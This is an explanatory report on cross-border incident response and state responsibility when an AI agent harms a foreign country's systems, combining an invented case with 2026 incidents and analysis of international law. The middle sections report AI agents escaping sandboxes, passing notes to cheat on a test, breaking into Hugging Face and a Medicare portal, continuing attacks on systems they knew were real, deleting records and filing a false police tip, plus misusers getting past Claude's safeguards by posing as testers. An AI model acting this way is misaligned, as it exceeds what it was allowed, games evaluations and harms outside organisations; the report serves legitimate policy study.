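# Cross-border incident response when one country's AI system harms another's infrastructure

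## The problem, the parties and an example

Cross-border incident response is the work that governments, companies and technical teams do when a computer incident that began in one country damages systems in another. Most of the law and practice behind it was developed to deal with human attackers, whether criminals after money or foreign intelligence services. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take many steps on computers without a person approving each one. Existing law and practice suit agents badly because an agent can break into a system or shut it down without anyone ordering it to. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, argue that security frameworks designed for human adversaries and identifiable operators are already under strain, because agents can now function as attackers in their own right. Two OpenAI models did so in 2026, when they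 attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face on their own. A news report, Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026), described the question in its title as untested.

A cross-border case involves at least two countries, and often more. The home state is the country where the lab (the company that develops and normally runs the model) is based and runs the model. The affected state is the country whose infrastructure was harmed. A transit state is a third country whose servers the agent passed through. There may be several transit states, since these attacks travel through rented cloud computers all over the world.

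### An invented case

The following case is an invention, with letters in place of countries.

A lab in State A is testing what a new AI agent can do. Labs often run such tests with the usual safeguards switched off. The agent works inside a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no access to the internet or other systems, but it finds a way out. It reaches a rented server in State C, and from there it enters the control system of a power distributor in State B and disables it. Nobody at the lab instructed or wanted this. The outage leaves 300,000 households without power for nine hours, and the damage comes to 40 million euros. Engineers in B find one foreign address in their logs, that of the server in C. They have no evidence pointing to A, the lab or an AI model.

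The loss averages about 130 euros per household. That is serious for B, but well below the scale at which governments start to talk about armed attack, so most of B's options are in ordinary law and diplomacy.

A power distributor is clearly critical infrastructure, the systems that support essential services to the public. A website for sharing AI models would be harder to classify. No binding international list defines the category. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), each state decides which of its sectors are critical. The report lists energy, water, transport, telecommunications, finance and elections only as examples. B's designation therefore counts even if A disagrees. This matters because several of the UN norms on state behaviour in cyberspace apply only to critical infrastructure, including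 one on answering another state's request for help.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. A developer's loss of control over its model is enough by itself, even before anyone has shown harm. Severe harm also qualifies if other countries have to help contain it. The invented case seems to meet the loss-of-control criterion as soon as the agent leaves the sandbox, so repairs by B's engineers alone may not be enough. This is open to dispute, because when the researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, their example of a misaligned autonomous agent was rated one level lower, as a matter for sharing information and offering support.

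Their more useful observation is that in some AI incidents no single party can see both the path the danger took and the harm it did. The outage in B is such a case, because the lab has the agent's logs, a hosting company in C has the server's records, and the distributor has the broken control system. Much of the response consists of bringing this evidence together across two borders.

### Who acts

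The operator of the damaged system acts first, because the distributor's engineers are the first to notice the outage. They disconnect what they can and start restoring service. They usually call the national CERT, or computer emergency response team. A CERT handles security incidents for a country, a sector or an organisation, and some countries call it a CSIRT. B's CERT helps with the repair and writes to its counterpart in C about the address in the logs. The United Nations experts urged states to keep politics away from these teams and respect their independence, which is partly why two CERTs may cooperate while their governments are quarrelling.

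Police and prosecutors in B open a criminal case if they suspect a crime, and try to secure evidence before someone deletes it. B's foreign ministry deals with C, and later with A. An AI regulator may also be involved, where the law provides for one. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", and California's SB 53 has a category of "critical safety incidents". Although the outage happened in B, the regulator with the most authority over the lab, including the ability to question it, may well be in A.

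Another party is the lab, which may be able to stop the agent at its source and has the best record of what the agent did. Labs sometimes disclose such incidents themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company notified each US agency whose website was involved in one, and briefed the White House. Those agencies were in the lab's own country. Labs are less used to contacting a power distributor abroad, and the lab may not even know that its agent has been in the distributor's systems.

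### Three tracks at different speeds

These parties work on technical containment, criminal investigation, and dealings between states. All three can start on the day of the outage, but they then diverge, mainly because each requires a different kind of knowledge about who did it.

Technical containment only requires identifying a machine. B's engineers can block the address in C on suspicion alone and unblock it later if they were wrong. A private company can also act without waiting for any government. For example, the think tank CEPA reports that hours before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Microsoft detected destructive malware aimed at Ukrainian networks, alerted Kyiv and sent out new protections through its own security software.

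A criminal investigation needs a suspect and evidence that a court will accept. B's police have no powers over a server in C. They normally have to use mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure for obtaining evidence for a criminal case from another state, which often takes months. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, have a quicker, 24-hour contact network. But only parties to the convention can use it, and only for certain law-enforcement purposes, according to an article in Just Security about sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok.

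Diplomacy can begin with a phone call and still take the longest to reach a result. A government that accuses another has to be ready to defend the accusation, and the United Nations experts wrote that such accusations "should be substantiated". The same Just Security article finds that there are no rapid diplomatic channels for AI harms, except where a harm falls into an older category such as cybercrime. A disabled power grid looks much more like cybercrime than a deepfake does, so B is probably better placed than the countries that had to deal with Grok. But an unintended outage may not be a crime at all.

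In practice, governments mix the tracks. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 occasions on which four governments publicly blamed someone for a cyber operation: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. The governments did so through political and technical channels, criminal law and economic sanctions. An indictment may be meant for a foreign ministry as much as for a judge. The tracks can also interfere with each other. For example, an engineer who wipes an infected machine to restore power may destroy logs that a prosecutor will later want.

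### Finding the source and finding a state responsible

*Attribution* means working out who was behind an intrusion. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates attribution to a machine, to the perpetrator who set the activity going (often a person at a keyboard), and to the party ultimately responsible. On the first day, B has identified only a machine. In an ordinary case, its investigators would trace the machine to a person, and the person to whoever employed or paid them. If an agent acted on its own, they may trace the activity correctly and still find no one at the keyboard.

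Lawyers distinguish technical attribution from legal attribution. Technical attribution means finding out which machines, software and people an intrusion came from. Legal attribution means finding that certain conduct counts as a state's under international law. In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) treat technical findings as evidence for legal attribution, never as a substitute for it. They also distinguish political attribution, the public naming of a culprit, which cannot by itself justify countermeasures. Canada makes the same distinctions in its official position and adds that no state has to publish the basis for its attribution. The NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE has collected Canada's position with those of other states.

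Even if B's investigators trace the intrusion from C back to the lab in A with certainty, they have not shown that A itself did anything. The lab is a private company, and the United Nations experts cautioned that the origin of an activity in a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The same caution applies to C, whose only connection with the outage is a rented server.

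To hold A responsible, B must show an internationally wrongful act, which is conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations. Autonomous systems make attribution harder to establish. Chen and colleagues warn that such systems may run with little or no human intervention, obscuring the human agency on which state responsibility has traditionally rested.

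### Treaty, custom and norm

The second half, the obligation, can come from a treaty or from customary law. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that have joined it. If B belongs to the Budapest Convention and C does not, B's police cannot use the convention's network to reach C, even in an urgent case.

Customary international law binds states without their signature. It arises when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Showing that a custom exists takes a good deal of evidence. The main rules on attribution, for example, come from a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001 and that states have never turned into a treaty. Chen and colleagues argue that these rules are still custom, because states rely on them when they plead before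 international tribunals, the International Court of Justice has repeatedly endorsed them, and leading scholars agree. As further evidence, they cite UN compilations of decisions, one of which lists 163 cases that referred to the articles between 2001 and early 2016. Later compilations list another 86, 83 and 88.

There is much less evidence of custom specific to cyberspace. It is still disputed, for instance, whether any special rules of attribution exist for cyber operations. Lawyers therefore pay close attention when governments publish their legal views, as a number did through the UN expert group in 2021. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* expected those statements to contribute significantly to *opinio juris*.

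A non-binding norm is a standard that states have agreed to expect of one another without making it law. The main set here is the eleven UN norms of state behaviour in cyberspace. A UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drew them up in 2015, and the General Assembly, by consensus, called on all members to follow them. A later UN working group stated in 2021, in a text the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, that norms do not replace or alter states' binding obligations. If A ignores a norm, B can complain in public and in private, but it has no legal claim on that ground alone. The norms are still useful, partly because they are more practical than much of the binding law. They cover, for example, whom to notify and the other side's duty to acknowledge the message.

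None of these rules binds the lab directly. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes that international law does not bind companies and has no central enforcement mechanism even against states. B can reach the lab through its own national law or A's.

### Misuse, unintended action and four variants

B's options also depend on what people intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, separates misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, from malfunction, in which the system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. An unintended action is a malfunction in which a model does something harmful that no person instructed or wanted. The commands that reach the distributor's control system might be identical in either case, and the logs in B do not record what the people at the other end intended.

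The experts accept that the line between intended and unintended actions can be unclear. Suppose a lab asks an agent to attack a practice target inside a sandbox, and the agent attacks a real target outside it. The action is still unintended, since no one wanted the harm that followed. But because the lab had asked for an attack, a prosecutor might take more interest than if the agent had been sorting invoices.

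The basic case is an unintended action by a private lab that had no warning. Each variant below changes one fact about it, but the outage in B stays the same.

1. B warns A and the lab while the agent is still active, and neither acts. Nobody intended the harm at the outset, but from then on a government and a company both know of it and let it continue.
2. The lab was working under a contract with A's defence ministry. The agent does just what it did before, but there is now a link between the lab's work and the state, and B will want to know how much control came with the money.
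3. A criminal customer of the lab directed the agent at the distributor. This is misuse. There is a person to identify and prosecute, and the lab's account records may be the quickest way to find them.
4. An unknown person ran a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. B may never learn whether that person wanted the outage or merely lost control of the agent. The company that trained the model may be in A while the computer that ran it stands somewhere else entirely, so it is unclear which country is the home state. Nor can the developer switch the model off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such models after release, and that people can run them where no one is monitoring, which makes misuse harder to trace.

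## What happened in the 2026 incidents

By the autumn of 2026, four American labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) had acknowledged that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody at the labs had asked for the break-ins. Most happened during evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, and most came to light weeks or months later. The dates matter because a company's or government's duties often depend on what it knew and when.

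### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-documented case began with ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI was running it on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model the company never meant to release. The agents worked in a sandbox and could fetch software packages only through an internal server. On July 8 some of them reached the internet through that server.

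The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. The agents had begun leaving notes for one another on the package server, and 93 percent of the tasks in those notes came from the unsolved group. They inferred that Hugging Face, which also hosts datasets, might have the answers.

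The agents got in by combining leaked credentials with security flaws, some previously unknown, in software the two companies ran. From July 11 to 13 they ran their own code on 41 workers, the server processes that handle datasets for the site. Within 13 hours they went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They copied four private code repositories, some private data and a large number of passwords and keys.

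The attack passed through other companies' systems, much like the rented server in State C. The agents took over a customer's application at Modal, which rents out computing power, and launched much of the attack from there. The customer had left the application open to anyone, and Modal reported no breach of its own platform. The agents also stored stolen material in a stranger's account on another service. In a July 28 update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services, two of which the agents had only read. The technical report mentions Hugging Face servers in four cloud regions but does not name them, so it is unclear how many countries the intrusion reached.

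Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and stopped it. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, the company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, gone to law enforcement, and established that an AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. It did not know whose system it was. It considered that someone might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards, or run a freely downloadable model that had none. Both explanations involved misuse, and both were wrong. State B's engineers would probably also assume misuse, since a power distributor has far less expertise in AI than Hugging Face.

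OpenAI did not know the source of the intrusion either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that were attacking its own research systems. During that investigation, staff found credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face and realized the two attacks were connected. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and published the news on July 21. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems that weekend, the link might have taken much longer to find.

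### The warning signs at OpenAI

The invented case assumes a lab that had no warning. That does not quite describe OpenAI, whose technical report lists a series of earlier events:

- On May 8, an agent in a training run had a task that it could not complete without the internet. It tried to break through the package server and failed.
- On May 26, agents did reach the internet through that server. Others, which had got online by a different route, used leaked credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face's own site. Around the same time, an internal team observed some disallowed internet access.
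- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 4, heavy activity by the agents knocked the package server out. Responders found the next day that someone had taken administrator control of it. They replaced the server, and the cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

Agents were back on the internet on July 8. OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that agents were passing messages to one another. It also accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anyone arguing that the company was careless would first cite June 27, when people looked at the right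 test and let it run.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on July 23. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic identified the cases on July 24 and sent out notices on July 27. It reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third when it published.

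These models did not have to escape. Through a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using, the connection to the internet was open. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access and asked the model to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the target was real:

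- *Claude Opus 4.7* had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, and it carried on.
- *Claude Mythos 5* uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public store for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. Early on, its reasoning had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then settled on the view that everything was simulated.
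- *An internal research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic at first described all this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but in a follow-up assessment it attributed the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also regretted having made strong claims about what the models believed. Its researchers had re-run the models from points midway through each incident, sometimes with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most of the re-runs, so it may have stopped only by luck in the original incident. The assessment also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and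 deleted records.

These findings do not turn the incidents into misuse, but they do weaken the explanation that the models had simply received bad information.

The same assessment disclosed a fourth case, older than the other three. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's first search missed the relevant records, and the company found the case only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the long delays partly to the company having reviewed only a sample of transcripts for most evaluations, and only after the evaluations had run.

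### Meta, Google and a British government test

Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. In the statement that The News carried, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the same testing company. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person familiar with the matter who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Changing systems would be more serious than reading files, but the claim rests on one anonymous source.

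Google's case took longer to become public. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. Each time, the model stopped the intrusion after determining that the company was real. Google knew by July and confirmed the hacks on September 18, after the newspaper asked about them. It had not thought them worth announcing because, by its account, the companies suffered no harm.

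An OpenAI model also broke into a system during an Irregular test, so models from all four labs have now done so in this one contractor's evaluations. If a lab is in one country and the contractor's computers are in another, the affected state may have two governments to approach.

In another case, from July 25 to 28, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran cyber tests in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts. In the worst, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and emailed the maintainers under invented names. It failed, and the institute knew of no harm. The state was much more closely connected to the act than in the hypothetical case, because a state body was operating the American company's model when the model targeted outsiders.

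### The Australian Medicare portal

In the clearest cross-border incident, an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending, not to take part in a hacking test. Early on June 19, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It broke in and retrieved both public and non-public files.

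Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct the response to the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. It did not write to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

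The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or deleted data. The political reaction was much larger. On September 24, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement of the breach. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) described officials as furious about the delay. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force (*OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, The Queenslander, 2026). On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish its findings (*Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, Bot Mutiny, 2026).

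The agent's assigned task may be the most important detail for a lawyer. OpenAI had asked its models to attack a different target in the Hugging Face case, whereas it had asked for research in the Australian case.

### Smaller actions on public websites

Some agents caused trouble without breaking into anything, such as in the actions on US agencies' websites that Anthropic disclosed on October 9. In most of these, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Willison's log quotes a New York Times report that the agents submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

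In one action in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled no one, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called that delay "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact of these actions minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

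The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public store of software, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed that attack. The list of known incidents from 2026 therefore depends a good deal on who has looked for them, and it may still grow.

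### A case of misuse for comparison

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a very different kind of attack in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that the company judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty targets around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack.

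Unlike in the Hugging Face intrusion, people had chosen the targets and wanted the data, and they had Anthropic accounts that the company could trace and close. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days, during which it banned accounts, notified victims and contacted the authorities.

In the misuse case, the operators got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing authorised testing. In the 2026 incidents, the models really were being tested, and some entered real systems partly because they treated the target as part of the exercise. So an investigator who recovers an agent's reasoning and finds many references to a test cannot tell from that alone whether the case is misuse or an accident.

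Anthropic's finding about China is a company's judgement about who was behind an operation, and does not amount to legal attribution.

### How long everything took

The table sets out the main dates for the unintended actions. All are in 2026.

| Incident | Act | Lab found it | Victim told | Made public | Act to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16 by the victim, July 21 by the lab | 9 days |
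| Anthropic: first three cases | From April | July 24 | July 27, one victim later | July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August | No date given | After August 31 | At least 6 months |
| Google: three companies | May | By July | No date given | September 18 | Unknown |
| Meta: one company | No date given | No date given | No date given | August 5 | Unknown |
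| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | By September 24 | 83 days |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | About two months later | October | About two months |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected the intruder on its own. The two organisations that Anthropic first contacted had not noticed anything, and Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI's email. The distributor in State B would notice a power outage at once, but if an agent only entered its systems and looked around, State B might hear of it months later from a company abroad, or not at all.

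Much of the delay came before the labs knew about the incidents. Anthropic sent notices three days after identifying its first three cases, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. But in the Medicare case, at least 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. A duty to report faster would have helped Australia, but it would have done little for Anthropic's earliest victims, because for most of that time nobody at the lab knew there was anything to report.

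### How the incidents differ from the invented case

The invented case has a foreign victim, critical infrastructure and physical consequences. None of the 2026 incidents described here combined all of them.

Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris, so the attack on it was at most partly cross-border. Its site is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and the attack exposed data and credentials but caused no physical harm. Anthropic's July post did not name the three organisations or their countries, so one of those cases may have crossed a border without the public knowing. The most concrete damage in those three cases was the deletion of records. Meta and Google also described their victims only as companies, and neither reported physical harm. The websites in Anthropic's October disclosure included those of the State Department and the Philadelphia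 police, which are public bodies but are in the same country as Anthropic.

The Medicare incident was the one with a foreign victim, a government body. Australia would decide whether a statistics portal counts as critical infrastructure, but according to the accounts given here, the agent did not interrupt medical care or payments. The 2025 espionage campaign also had foreign victims, including government agencies, but the harm was stolen information, and people had ordered the campaign.

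It is hard to judge how far these incidents were from causing a blackout. Administrator access like the agents gained at Hugging Face would normally let an intruder shut machines down as well as read their data. The agents were looking for test answers, and shutting machines down would not have helped them. But the equipment that controls a power grid differs from a website's servers, and operators often keep it on a separate network. None of these incidents tested that separation.

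## When a model's act counts as the act of a state

Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) defines an internationally wrongful act as an action or omission that is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations. Attribution and breach are independent, so a ministry can harm a neighbouring country without breaking any international rule, and a private citizen can cause serious harm there for which no state is responsible.

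Article 2 mentions neither damage nor intent because the Commission left each obligation to determine whether either is required. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group. But a state that has agreed by treaty to pass a law breaches the treaty by not passing it, even if nobody is harmed. So State B cannot hold State A responsible merely by showing that the outage caused losses, though State A may be responsible even if nobody intended the outage.

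### Whose conduct is the state's

States can act only through people, but as a general rule private people do not act for the state. The Commission rejected the idea that a state should answer for everyone connected to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. One of its precedents dates from 1923, when the chairman and several members of a commission marking the Greek-Albanian border were murdered on Greek soil. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take reasonable measures to prevent it or to pursue the criminal.

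Four of the Commission's articles matter most for an AI lab:

- *State organs (Article 4).* Whatever a ministry, army, court or town council does in its official capacity is the state's act. The rank of the official is irrelevant.
- *Bodies with governmental authority (Article 5).* A private company's conduct counts if the law gives it public powers and it is using them at the time. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it detains a passenger, but not when it sells a ticket. A government shareholding does not settle the matter.
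- *Instructions, direction or control (Article 8).* Private conduct counts if the people involved acted, in the words of the International Law Commission, "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state.
- *Adoption (Article 11).* A state can make private conduct its own afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it.

The standard example of adoption is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, but it held Iran responsible for the occupation itself from the point when Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it. A government does not adopt an AI agent's break-in by learning about it or defending the lab in public. If A's intelligence service took over the agent's access to the power distributor and kept using it, B would have a much stronger argument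 for adoption.

### How much control is enough

Most disputes about private groups concern the meaning of "control" in Article 8. The ICJ set a demanding test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held that even a "preponderant or decisive" American role in this support and in choosing targets would not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. For that, the United States would have needed *effective control* of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. It was still responsible for its own officials' actions, including arming and training the contras.

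In 1999 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. Under this test, the acts of an organised armed group count as a state's if the state has *overall control* of the group. This means the state supports the group and helps to coordinate or plan its general military activity, even if it doesn't order each act. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges still required specific instructions or later approval from the state.

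The ICJ declined to apply the tribunal's overall-control test in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It reasoned that the tribunal had not needed to settle the law of state responsibility to try an individual, and that the test accepted too weak a connection between a state and a group's conduct. It therefore held that Serbia was not responsible for committing the massacre at Srebrenica, though it had failed in its duty to prevent it.

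Scholars have argued about the judgment ever since, including over whether the Court treated Article 8 as a proper rule of attribution. *State Responsibility for Acts of Non-State Actors* questions the view that it did not. Rikhof and Cocan (2019), in *Control in International Law*, also trace the concept of control through criminal law, human rights law and the law of statehood, so a ruling on control in one field is not automatically a precedent in another. For a claim between two states, effective control is the safer test to assume.

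The Court also allowed a group to be treated as an organ of a state if the group is *completely dependent* on that state, so that it is only the state's instrument. A government that had taken over a lab in practice, though not formally, might meet that standard, but one that was only a large customer or important investor would not.

### The case against State A, step by step

B's argument that A is responsible needs five premises, but the popular version has only two: A's lab ran the model, and the model harmed B.

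1. The lab ran the agent.
2. The agent caused the outage in B.
3. What the agent did counts as the lab's conduct.
4. The lab's conduct counts as A's.
5. That conduct breached an obligation that A owed to B.

Whether the lab ran the agent and whether the agent caused the outage are questions of fact, and the lab's logs would probably contain the answers. The link between the agent and the lab is harder to establish than it looks, because nobody at the lab chose the target, but suppose that B succeeds.

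For a private lab, the argument fails because the lab's conduct does not count as A's. Calling it "A's lab" means only that the company is based in A. The company is not an organ of A and has no public powers. No official told it to run the test, and A has not adopted the result. A licence would not change this, because it would only permit the company to run the test, not instruct it to.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal was not an act of the United States merely because OpenAI is an American company. The same is true of an incident in Germany in the spring of 2026. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a 2026 post, the international law blog EJIL: Talk! describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Australia and Germany could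 still ask whether American officials had failed in their own duty of due diligence, but that is a separate claim about the officials' conduct.

### A defence contract and a criminal customer

If the lab was working for A's defence ministry, the money alone would not make the outage A's act. The United States gave the contras far more support than a research contract provides, and the International Court of Justice still did not attribute their acts to it. B would have to find out what the ministry asked for and how much say officials had in the test that went wrong.

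If the ministry had paid for a general study of AI and security, B would have very little basis for attributing the act to A. If its officers had chosen the test, watched it run and been able to stop it at any moment, B could argue that they had effective control. If the ministry had ordered the lab to break into the distributor's network, that instruction alone would make the act A's. Kubo Mačák, who has studied how Article 8 applies to cyber operations, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards, so B needs to satisfy only one.

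The difficult case is an agent that is ordered to attack a replica of a power grid inside a sandbox but gets out and attacks a real one. The Commission thinks that a state which gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally accept the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. It suggests asking whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. B would argue that the agent did exactly what the ministry wanted, only to the wrong grid, while A would argue that staying inside the sandbox was the most important part of the instructions. A's argument seems stronger, unless its officers were also running the test.

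The overall control test would help B, because a ministry that funds a lab's programme and helps plan it looks a little like a state backing an armed group. But the Tadić judges designed the test for military organisations, and the ICJ has rejected it for claims of this kind.

Now suppose a criminal customer of the lab directed the agent at the distributor. Like the lab, the customer is a private party, so A is not responsible for the attack. If the customer turns out to be an intelligence officer of State D, the attack is D's act under Article 4, even though the model, the company and the servers are all in A. Misuse can therefore be easier for B to attribute to a state than an accident is, because misuse involves a person who may work for one.

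Anthropic blamed a 2025 espionage campaign on a group sponsored by the Chinese state. To hold China responsible, a state in B's position would still have to prove that the operators were Chinese officials, or acted on China's instructions or under its effective control. If so, the campaign was China's act and not that of the United States. But "sponsored" can also describe money, shelter or encouragement, which are not enough under the Nicaragua case.

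### When a state agency runs the agent

Attribution is much easier if a government agency in A runs the test itself. The agency is an organ of the state, so its decision to start the test is A's decision. The UK's AI Security Institute was in roughly this position in July 2026, when Mythos 5 targeted an open-source project during one of the institute's tests. EJIL: Talk! describes a hypothetical military version, in which a state uses a model to defend its networks and the model launches an operation against another state without its operators' knowledge.

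A state cannot escape responsibility for its human officials by arguing that they exceeded their instructions, though A's government might try this defence for the agent. Under Article 7, an organ acting in its official capacity acts for the state even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys orders. In the Caire case of 1929, the claims commission held Mexico responsible after Mexican officers killed a Frenchman who refused to give them money. It would have excused Mexico only if the killing had no connection with the officers' official function.

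It is less clear that Article 7 covers an AI agent. Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, relied on the article in March 2026 to argue that states remain responsible for AI systems they deploy. But if the agency's staff followed their orders and only the software departed from them, no official exceeded their authority. Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) makes this objection, arguing that Article 7 applies to the official who approved the system and that the system is neither an organ nor a person.

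B does not really need Article 7. It can treat the agent as equipment and base its claim on the decision to switch it on. In March 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan after what India described as a technical malfunction. India admitted the firing and expressed regret, and did not suggest that the malfunction meant the firing was not its own act.

### Boutin, Gaeta and the autonomous system

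Whether the equipment analogy still works for a highly autonomous system is disputed. Most of the literature concerns weapons. The United Nations has led efforts towards a legal instrument on them since 2016, according to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026). The reasoning applies quite well to a civilian agency, although the agency, unlike an army fielding a weapon, may not expect its system to cause harm.

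Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, starts from the point that the Commission's rules all concern human conduct. A harmful result that does not originate in something a person did or failed to do cannot make a state responsible. She then argues that the human conduct must have caused the breach, or contributed to it, and works through four kinds of system:

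- With a *vision aid*, the soldier using it still sees and decides, so the soldier's conduct is the basis for attribution.
- An *air defence system in automatic mode* leaves its operator very little time to intervene. The conduct that matters is that of the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits.
- A *system that recommends targets* formally leaves the choice to an operator, who may be unable to check its recommendations. Depending on how real the operator's control was, attribution rests on the operator or on the people who adopted the system.
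- A *future system that develops beyond human control* may have too weak a link to any human conduct.

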